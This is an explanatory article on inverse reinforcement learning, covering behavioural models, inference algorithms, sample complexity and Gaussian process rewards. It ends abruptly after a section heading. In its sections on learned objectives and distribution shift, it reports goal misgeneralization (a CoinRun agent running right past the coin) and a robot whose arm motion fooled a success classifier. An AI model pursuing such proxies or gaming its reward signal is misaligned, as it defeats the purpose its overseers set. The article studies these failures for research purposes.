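# Inferring an agent's reward or fitness function from its behaviour, and how well the result holds when conditions change

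## What it means to infer an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The agent may be a driver in traffic, an animal looking for food or a trained computer program. The observer takes a record of the agent's situations and actions and looks for a scoring rule under which those actions make sense. Economists do something similar when they infer shoppers' tastes from their purchases. According to *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), the difference is that work on preferences mostly deals with single decisions, while IRL deals with long sequences of them.

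A McGill (2024) lecture traces the idea of inferring an objective from behaviour to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of "inverse optimal control" and solved it for systems with a single input. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the version with rewards in 1998. According to LessWrong's summary, one of his reasons was that humans and animals have no directly visible reward function.

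### The forward problem

IRL borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting a numerical score. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues built a toy world with all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. An agent moves around a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to open the box and eat on the next step, while the box is half-open.

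A *state* describes the situation completely enough that nothing earlier matters for what comes next. Here it includes the agent's position, whether the agent is hungry, and whether each box is open, half-open or closed. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, which here means stepping in one of four directions, opening a box or eating. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action. For instance, an open box falls shut with probability 0.1 at every step. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

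A *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each state, action and next state, in which case one writes it R(s, a, s′). The observer models the agent as seeking a high total, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. The discounted total over one run is the *return*:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Singh and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a meal a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as a meal now. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest expected return from that point on. A *Markov decision process*, the standard model in the field, consists of the states, actions, dynamics, starting conditions, reward and discount factor.

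Within one environment, averaging a reward R(s, a, s′) over the possible next states gives an equivalent reward R(s, a) that doesn't depend on the next state. But as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the two are equivalent only under the dynamics used to compute the average. For example, if the original reward is for arriving at a box, the averaged version rewards the agent for stepping towards the box, even after someone has put a wall in the way.

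### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of extracting the reward function from an agent's optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They had two uses in mind, learning a skill from a skilled performer and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. In the easiest case they treated, the observer knows the whole policy and can list one reward per state. In a harder case, there are infinitely many states and the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of features. In the realistic case, the observer has only a finite set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of the agent's states and actions.

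For the easiest case they proved an exact test, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces. Let R be the list of rewards, and call whatever action the agent takes in each state a₁. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ the table under some alternative action a. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

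In this condition, (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state if the agent carries on as observed. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ compares the average return from the states that the observed action leads to with the average return from those the alternative leads to. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the observed behaviour lead, on average, to a better state. Every R that satisfies it is a solution, including a reward of zero everywhere and a great many others. Ng and Russell already treated the existence of so many solutions as the key issue.

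Their version assumes that the agent acts optimally. Skalse and Abate state the problem more loosely. An observer sees a policy that somehow results from an unknown reward function, and tries to find a reward as similar as possible to that function. To get from policy to reward, the observer needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. Optimality is one such model, and the other common ones amount to optimality with noise. The observer must also choose what counts as similar, which depends on what they want the reward for.

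### Reward, represented goal and fitness

The phrase "what the agent is optimising" has at least three meanings, and these can pick out different objectives for the same agent. It can mean the reward function that accounts for the agent's behaviour, a goal that the agent represents internally and uses to choose its actions, or the *fitness function*, which is the score by which a selection process, training process or supervisor judges the behaviour. The agent need not represent or pursue that score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call these three the behavioural objective, the mesa-objective and the base objective. They define the behavioural objective as whatever perfect IRL would recover. Even perfect IRL therefore yields only a reward function that fits the behaviour, and conclusions about internal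 goals or fitness need a further argument.

The box world shows how reward can differ from fitness, which is the amount of food the agent eats in its lifetime. Singh and colleagues gave each of 54,000 reward functions to a learning agent and counted the meals. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward that tracked only meals led to fewer meals than one that also took account of the boxes. The better reward gave 0.5 for being fed with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. It gave a hungry agent -0.05 per step, or -0.01 when a box was half-open. Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the period without food, so they were ready when the food came. They then ran back and forth between the two boxes, while agents with the meals-only reward mostly stayed by one box and waited for it to shut. An observer who recovered the better reward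 perfectly would find an incentive to open boxes that is not in the fitness function.

In the familiar case of evolution, selection roughly favours the spread of genes, yet people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an evocative analogy. For trained AI systems, the training score may be only part of the fitness function. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, count a pattern of computation inside a model as fit to the degree that the actions it causes lead to it having influence once the model is in use. If developers also screen their models on separate tests, passing those tests is also part of fitness.

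Represented goals are harder to identify. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a designer searched through possible shapes to find a bottle cap that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. It still has a behavioural objective of a sort, because it scores perfectly on a rule that gives one point for doing what a bottle cap does. A rule like this can be written for any system, so the existence of a reward function that fits a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system represents a goal.

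In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) propose a way to exclude things like bottle caps, which have no goal. They calculate how probable the observed behaviour is if some reward function drives it, averaging over candidate reward functions, and how probable it is if it comes from a fixed rule with no aim, averaging over candidate rules. They attribute a goal only if the first probability is higher. The result depends on how much weight each candidate gets beforehand, and it still describes only behaviour.

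Experiments by Langosco and colleagues give a reason to study an agent's internals as well as its behaviour. They trained an agent in a video game called CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Its behaviour fitted the objective "go right", even though it had been rewarded for reaching the coin. The agent's network had two parts, an actor that picks moves and a critic that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies for the coin, so a search inside the network for the agent's goal would have found two candidates.

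Researchers disagree about the extent to which such questions have answers. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching an agent or by probing its internal states. For example, a player who wins a tennis match may have wanted only to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. And to train a classifier that detects goals in a network's internal states, a researcher must first decide which networks have goals.

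Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, are more hopeful. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through text mazes to a goal square. In mazes that contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The moves alone cannot show whether the model had collecting keys as a goal or planned badly, because a lack of ability can look like a different goal. So they trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map that included the agent's position and the goal's. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. The map helps in assessing ability, because researchers can judge a move against the maze as the model represented it. It helps less in identifying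 the model's goal, because an agent could hold the same map without trying to reach the goal square.

### Why the reward and not a copy

If the only aim is a machine that behaves like the expert, one can train a policy directly on the demonstrations without inferring a reward, a method called behavioural cloning. Ng and Russell preferred to infer the reward because they thought it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell argued that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a copied policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it. The reward function still applies after the change, and one can use it to work out a new policy.

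In the box world, an open box stays open for ten steps on average, and the walk to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent gets the most food by walking to the other box after a meal. If the boxes instead closed after two steps on average, waiting by one box would yield more food, but an agent with the copied policy would still walk. An observer who knew that the original agent was after food, and knew about the new boxes, could predict that it would stay put.

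This advantage exists only in principle until someone shows that the inferred reward is good enough to transfer. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained under. But they add that demonstrations from a single environment determine only part of the reward, and the undetermined part may matter in other environments. Skalse and Abate conclude something similar for all the standard behavioural models. They find that the ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, but that nothing guarantees robust transfer to a new one, which was the reason for inferring a reward.

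### Imitation and understanding

How accurate an inferred reward must be depends on its purpose. Imitating an expert's performance does not require recovering the expert's exact reward function. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) tries to recover that function and may never succeed, but they prove that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward.

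Someone who studies an animal, or asks what objective a trained model has, wants to know the reward itself. Skalse and Abate say that for this use it is crucial that the inferred preferences capture the agent's true intentions as faithfully as possible. Steinhardt and Evans explain why a good fit to the data doesn't ensure this. Machine learning is good at achieving accuracy on observable signals, but is less helpful for determining whether a model has got its unobserved variables right. A reward function is an unobserved variable, so a model may predict every recorded action and still have the reward wrong.

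The two purposes also need different measures of success. To judge imitation, Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the value of the agent's policy with the value of the learner's, both under the true reward. Comparing the rewards directly would be misleading, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the optimal policy. Villin and colleagues use a stricter test that covers several different dynamics. For each one, they find the best policy for the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. This loss is the *regret*, and they look at the worst case across the whole set. If regret stays low under many different dynamics, there is some reason to treat the inferred reward as what the agent is after, at least for predicting what it will do. Both measures require knowing the true reward, so they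 can be used in simulations, where the experimenter wrote it, but not to check an inference about a wild animal.

### Four kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions under which an observer inferred a reward and those under which someone uses it. *Transfer* means using the inferred reward to predict or produce behaviour in an environment that differs in this way. Four kinds of shift can make transfer fail, and real cases often combine them.

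The dynamics may change while the states and actions stay the same, as when a robotics lab swaps in heavier objects or a driving simulator makes the road slippery. The same action then has different consequences, so the reward has to support a new plan.

New states or features may appear, or features that used to occur together may stop doing so. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores until the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that leads to similar optimal behaviour in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones. It proves that a policy that pursues the proxy can still count as approximately optimal if the situations that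 distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough in training. Pursuing a proxy in new conditions can be worse than doing nothing. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, then followed a partner that visited them in the wrong order. It ended with a large negative reward, where doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1.

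The agent may change, either because an engineer gives the inferred reward to a different robot or because the observed agent learns, gains abilities or acquires new aims. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that AI systems' motivations will change during use, particularly once the systems have better memory and communicate more effectively with one another. Greater ability can do harm even if the aims stay fixed. Ngo and colleagues, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned but biased model of reward. If its model of the world improves, it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

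Optimising the inferred reward can itself change the conditions, because the observer fits the reward to a limited range of behaviour and the highest-scoring behaviour may lie far outside that range. Robohub shows a robot whose task was to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier of successful outcomes as its reward function. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the robot had not done the task. The classifier's training data had contained no failures of that kind. The remedy in Stanford's *Reward Learning* slides is to keep updating the classifier during training, using the robot's own attempts as negative examples, though this can make training unstable.

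## How a reward is computed from demonstrations

Whether an inferred reward holds in new conditions depends partly on how the observer computed it. In most methods, the observer assumes a behavioural model that turns any candidate reward R into a policy π_R. The policy gives the *likelihood* of the demonstrations, the probability that an agent with reward R would have acted as the real agent did. The observer then searches for rewards that make this likelihood high.

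The probability of one recorded run is a product. It multiplies the probability of the starting state, of each action given the state, and of each next state given the state and action. Only the action probabilities depend on the agent's reward. If the observer knows the dynamics, everything else is the same for every candidate and drops out of the comparison. That leaves a sum over the recorded pairs of state and action:

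log L(R) = Σᵢ log π_R(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The dynamics still matter, because the observer needs them to work out π_R. How attractive an action is depends on where it leads.

### Three models of the agent

Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max_b Q\*(s′, b)]

Here b ranges over the actions available in the next state s′. An *optimal* agent takes only actions with the highest Q\*:

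π(a | s) > 0 only if Q\*(s, a) = max_b Q\*(s, b)

This model is brittle. If a reward explains 999 actions out of 1,000 and the last one was a slip, its likelihood is zero.

A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s, b))

The *inverse temperature* β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches optimal.

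The third model is *maximum causal entropy*. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the agent as maximising its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Its policy comes from three linked equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

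π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The Boltzmann formula calculates the value of the next state as if the agent will act optimally from then on. The maximum causal entropy formula instead uses a "soft" maximum, which is larger when there are several good options. An observer can compute the state values (V) and action values (Q) by working backwards from the end of a run, a procedure called soft value iteration.

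*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One is separate from the start, and the other two share their first stretch and then fork. Under the Boltzmann model, the agent takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the agent randomises over whole routes, as in the paper's model, it takes each route a third of the time.

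In the same example, suppose an observer sees a driver take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model implies that the routes are equally good, while the maximum causal entropy model implies that the separate route is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than either of the others. The inferred reward therefore depends on the model, and the observer can't tell from these choices which model is right.

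### A worked example

At a junction an agent goes left to A on 73% of its visits and right to B on the rest. The run ends there, so Q is just the reward for arriving, and the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models coincide. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B cancels the denominator:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Taking logarithms gives the inferred reward difference:

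r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) log(P(A) / P(B))

With β = 1, the difference between the two rewards is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Only this difference can be recovered from the behaviour, since rewards of 1 and 0 fit it as well as 101 and 100, or −4 and −5.

Even the difference depends on β. If the observer assumes β = 2, the same 73% gives a difference of about 0.5. Behaviour at this junction determines only the product of β and the reward difference, so the observer has to assume one to infer the other. The more careful the observer assumes the agent is, the milder the preference for A they will infer. Under the optimal model, the two rewards must be equal, because the agent sometimes goes left and sometimes right, and an optimal agent never chooses the lower reward.

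In practice, the observer would estimate the percentages from a finite record. With 73 left turns in 100 visits, the standard error of the log odds is √(1/73 + 1/27), or about 0.23. With 10,000 visits, it would be about 0.02. More visits make the estimate of the log odds more precise, but they don't help determine β.

### Linear programming and feature matching

The earliest of the main algorithms assumes an optimal agent and a fully known policy. Many rewards pass the optimality test in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. To choose among them, Ng and Russell maximised

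Σ_s [Q(s, a₁) − max_{a≠a₁} Q(s, a)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

over the rewards that pass the test and stay within a bound ±R_max. Here Q is the expected return if the agent carries on with the observed policy after the action. The bracket is the margin by which the observed action a₁ beats the next best. The last term penalises large rewards, and raising λ leaves non-zero rewards in fewer states.

Because the policy is known, every Q is a linear function of the rewards, so the problem is a *linear programme*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The observer never has to work out what a candidate reward would make the agent do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) had more success adding up the margins over all the alternative actions than using only the margin over the next best action, which can fail when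 several policies are optimal.

The margin and the penalty express the observer's preferences about rewards, and they can determine the result. Suppose the agent at the junction always goes left, and ignore discounting. If λ is below 1, the programme returns R_max for A and −R_max for B, so the bound the observer chose sets the size of the inferred preference. If λ is above 1, it returns zero for both.

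When the observer has demonstrations instead of a policy, the comparison has to be with policies that the algorithm generates itself. Abbeel and Ng worked this out for rewards of the form R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of known features of the state and w is a list of unknown weights. They defined a policy's *feature expectations* as the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average:

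μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ)]

The expected return of a policy π is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations μ have the same expected return for any weights w, so a learner can match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's weights.

Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

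A simpler version sets the weights to the difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of the closest mixture found so far. The two versions converged at similar speeds on grids of 128 by 128 squares. The simpler version also shows why good imitation need not yield a good reward, since its final weights are the small difference that the learner has not yet matched.

### Maximum entropy

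Matching feature expectations leaves open which policy to choose, since many policies and mixtures of policies match equally well. Ziebart and colleagues settled this with the *principle of maximum entropy*. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature counts, they took the most spread-out one, which favours no path beyond what the counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ with feature counts f_ζ is

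P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where θ is the list of reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

The weights that satisfy the matching condition are also the ones that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. An algorithm can find them by climbing the gradient of the log-likelihood:

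∇ log L(θ) = f_expert − Σ_s D_s f_s

The first term is the expert's average feature counts. The second is the counts expected under the model, where D_s is the average number of times an agent with the current weights would visit state s. If the expert's count for a feature is higher than the model's, that feature's weight goes up.

Suppose the only feature at the junction is "arrives at A", and the demonstrations go to A 73% of the time. With a weight of 0, the model predicts A half the time, so the gradient is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. Raising the weight by 0.23 brings the prediction to about 56% and the gradient down to 0.17. The steps shrink toward zero as the weight approaches 1, where the model also predicts 73%.

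Computing D_s, how often the agent visits each state, by listing every path is impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead used two sweeps. A backward sweep from the end of the run computes the action probabilities in each state, and a forward sweep from the start uses them to compute D_s. When each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum where the search could get stuck.

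They tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cars recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Given the start and end of a new trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The overlap was 77.3% for the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route.

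Most of the improvement came from learning what drivers care about, and less than two points came from changing the behavioural model. The test measures only prediction, not how close the inferred weights are to the drivers' own.

A taxi driver's choice of turn determines the next road. When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 method relies on an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the entropy of whole paths in such cases can bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, because some of that entropy comes from the environment.

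*Causal* entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at the time, and excludes randomness from the environment. The gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus the model's, and soft value iteration computes the policy. The method also extends to a reward computed by a neural network if the feature counts are replaced with the reward's gradients. The matching argument no longer justifies the result in that case, though Gleave and Toyer say the method still seems to work well in practice.

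Even without neural networks, the details of the calculation affect the learned reward. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that an exact version of the original method learned better rewards than approximate versions.

### Bayesian IRL

All the algorithms so far return one answer. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical set of demonstrations contains too little information for that, and computed a probability distribution over rewards instead. The observer starts with a *prior* P(R), which gives the plausibility of each reward before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' theorem combines it with the Boltzmann likelihood to give the *posterior*:

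P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ [exp(βQ\*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(sᵢ, b))]

At the junction, a flat prior gives a posterior shaped like a band along the line where r(A) − r(B) is about 1. The band's width depends on the number of visits. The posterior has this shape because the demonstrations constrain the difference between the two rewards but not their overall level.

The denominators in this formula depend on R, so they must be kept. Ramachandran and Amir write them as a normalising constant, and their proof that the calculation finishes quickly uses only the numerators. With 73 left turns and 27 right turns, the numerators multiply to exp(β(73r(A) + 27r(B))). This product is largest when both rewards are as high as the prior allows, so without the denominators the most probable rewards would be equal and would not show the agent's preference for A.

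PolicyWalk estimates the posterior's average by sampling, because no formula gives it. The algorithm keeps a current reward and the best policy for it. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward and checks whether the policy is still optimal. If it isn't, a few rounds of policy improvement are usually enough to find the new best policy, because a small change in reward rarely changes the best policy much. PolicyWalk always accepts a proposed reward with a higher posterior probability than the current one. It accepts a less probable reward with a chance equal to that reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. After enough steps, it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability.

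To estimate the reward, the observer can report the average of the samples, which has the lowest expected squared error. An observer who only wants to act well can compute the best policy for that average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy also minimises the expected loss over the posterior.

The prior serves the same purpose as the penalty in the linear programme. Ramachandran and Amir show that when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero. The prior makes this assumption explicit, and an observer can replace it with one better suited to the problem. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. Gaussian process models extend this idea.

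They also compared the two methods on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and nearly optimal agents. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards, and the resulting policies lost less reward. But Bayesian IRL is hard to scale. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, while descendants of maximum causal entropy IRL could handle simulated robots with continuous movements.

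### The cost of solving a control problem for every candidate

Most of these methods must work out what an agent with a candidate reward would do before they can score that reward. This requires solving a full planning problem, possibly thousands of times in one search. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary value iteration needs nearly 700 sweeps through all the states to cut its error by a factor of 1,000, so a search that tries 1,000 rewards from scratch would need nearly 700,000 sweeps. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes most IRL algorithms as iterating two coupled steps, and *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) calls this loop between reward and policy a major bottleneck.

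If the aim is only to imitate, the loop is sometimes unnecessary. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) turned the search for a policy at least as good as the expert's into a single linear programme, which ran up to a hundred times faster than existing methods in the paper's experiments.

Computing Q-values from a reward requires planning, but computing a reward from Q-values takes only one subtraction per state and action, R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore samples Q-values and computes the rewards from them. This makes each step much simpler, and the method scales better than PolicyWalk and also works with continuous states.

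Other methods start by estimating the demonstrator's policy. Under the maximum causal entropy model, log π(a | s) equals β(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so an estimate of the action probabilities gives the observer most of what they need to compute the reward. Ordinary machine learning can produce this estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses classification for this step and then recovers the reward with a few regressions.

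The loop-free method of 2026 applies a related idea to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. V doesn't depend on the action, so the slope of log π with respect to the action is β times the slope of Q. The method fits the demonstrator's actions with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and learns this kind of slope. It then recovers values and rewards in sequence, training each component once.

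*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the fact that the reward R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) always reproduces the policy π under the maximum causal entropy model, without any planning. At the junction, this reward is −0.31 for going left and −1.31 for going right, which differ by 1 as they should. But it is only the policy written in another form, so it would make the agent prefer left at that junction even if someone swapped A and B. To get a reward that could be useful elsewhere, the observer has to restrict the candidates, for instance to weighted sums of features of the places reached.

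### How many demonstrations are enough

*Sample complexity* is the number of demonstrations needed to bring some error below a chosen level. Abbeel and Ng proved an early bound. To come within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, a shortfall of at most 1 on a scale where returns can reach 10 takes about 12,000 demonstrations. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and fewer may do in practice. The expensive part is the square: halving ε quadruples the number.

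Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found an error bound for maximum causal entropy IRL that shrinks faster as demonstrations are added. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the expert's and learner's runs, which is zero when they are identical. Earlier bounds on the excess divergence, the part due to limited data, fell in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations. Theirs falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving the bound takes about twice the data instead of four times.

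The rate for the reward weights looks the same but is a weaker result, because it applies to the *squared* error; the error itself still falls as 1/√n. The squared error is weighted by how much each change in the weights would alter behaviour. For d features, this weighted squared error is about d/(βn) when the model of the agent is right and the outcome of each action is certain.

At the junction, with one feature and β = 1, the weighting factor is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2. After 100 visits the squared standard error is about 0.05, and multiplying it by the weighting factor gives 0.01, exactly 1/n. If the agent instead goes left 99% of the time, the factor drops to about 0.01, and the observer needs about 20 times as many visits to learn the reward difference to the same precision. An observer can therefore predict a reliable agent's next move with little data and still be very unsure how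 much the agent prefers A.

The result requires that runs have a fixed length, that the observer knows the dynamics, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Different sets of weights must also produce different behaviour. Separate weights for A and B would break this condition, because raising both by the same amount changes nothing, so one has to estimate the difference between them instead. If the agent doesn't fit the model exactly, the estimate still converges, but to the best-fitting reward in the chosen class, which may not be what the agent is pursuing.

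Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, when the model is correct and outcomes are certain, no method can beat their rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. When chance affects outcomes, a gap remains between their rate and the limit they can prove. Their method chooses the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable score. It compares whole runs, so luck in the outcomes affects the result. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, so luck doesn't distort it, and they expect it to make better use of the data. But when chance affects outcomes, its search can get stuck at local maxima. It remains an open question whether any method can be both efficient with data and practical to compute, and they have not yet tested their results in experiments.

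Inferring a reward has an advantage over copying the policy when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy, and copying has the advantage when the policy is simpler. Behavioural cloning reaches the same d/n rate when a simple formula with d features describes the expert's policy, so a faster rate alone doesn't favour inferring a reward.

If the observer doesn't know the dynamics, the learner also has to practise in the environment, so the error depends on the amount of practice as well as the number of demonstrations. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that learns a reward that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's. With N demonstrations and K practice runs, its error falls as 1/N + 1/K, so the number of each needed to reach an error of ε grows with 1/ε. Comparable general methods needed numbers that grow with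 1/ε².

This is consistent with *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), which proves that for an expert whose runs vary at random, the number of demonstrations must grow with 1/ε². That limit applies to the plain difference in return between expert and learner, whereas Zhou and colleagues bound a modified objective that penalises large rewards and departures from a reference policy. Their guarantee covers how well the learner imitates the expert under that objective, not how close the learned reward is to the expert's own.

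## Gaussian process models of the reward

Most of the methods so far either give every state a separate reward or make the reward a weighted sum of features. With separate rewards, the observer can't predict the reward of a state that wasn't in the original environment. A weighted sum extends to new states, but each feature adds the same amount whatever the others are, so it can't represent a preference such as "drive fast except near the police" unless someone has already supplied a feature for that combination. With a *Gaussian process* (GP), the observer treats the reward as an unknown function of the features and assumes mainly that similar states have similar rewards. The GP also gives an uncertainty estimate for every state, including those the agent never visited.

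### A distribution over functions

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A mean function, usually zero, gives the expected value at each point before any data. A *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two points. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that prior knowledge enters mainly through the kernel, because the kernel governs properties such as smoothness. When the function is a reward, x is usually a state's features. Two squares at opposite ends of a map can therefore have similar values of x, for instance if both are two steps from a red object.

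A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, with a separate *length scale* ℓⱼ for each feature j:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / ℓⱼ²)

Here s² is the variance of the reward at any single point before the observer has data. If two states differ only in feature j, their rewards are almost the same when the difference is much less than ℓⱼ, and almost independent when it is several times ℓⱼ. If ℓⱼ is very large, feature j is irrelevant to the reward.

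In ordinary GP regression, the observer has measured outputs y at known inputs, with noise of variance σ². Let K be the table of kernel values between those inputs, and k\* the list of kernel values between them and a new point x\*. The posterior at the new point is normal, with

mean = k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*

The variance starts at its prior value and falls by an amount that depends on how close the measured inputs are to the point being predicted. The outputs y don't appear in the variance formula, although they usually influence the choice of kernel.

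Suppose there is one feature, the prior variance and the length scale are both 1, and the observer knows that the reward at x = 0 is exactly 1. The formulas then reduce to a mean of exp(−x²/2) and a variance of 1 − exp(−x²):

| Distance from the known reward | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | nearly 1 |

Three length scales away, the known reward has almost no influence, so both figures are back near their prior values. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) describes the general case, in which the posterior mean approaches the prior mean far from the data. The distance at which this happens depends on the length scale. With a length scale of 3, the mean at x = 3 would be 0.61 instead of 0.01.

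### Learning from actions instead of rewards

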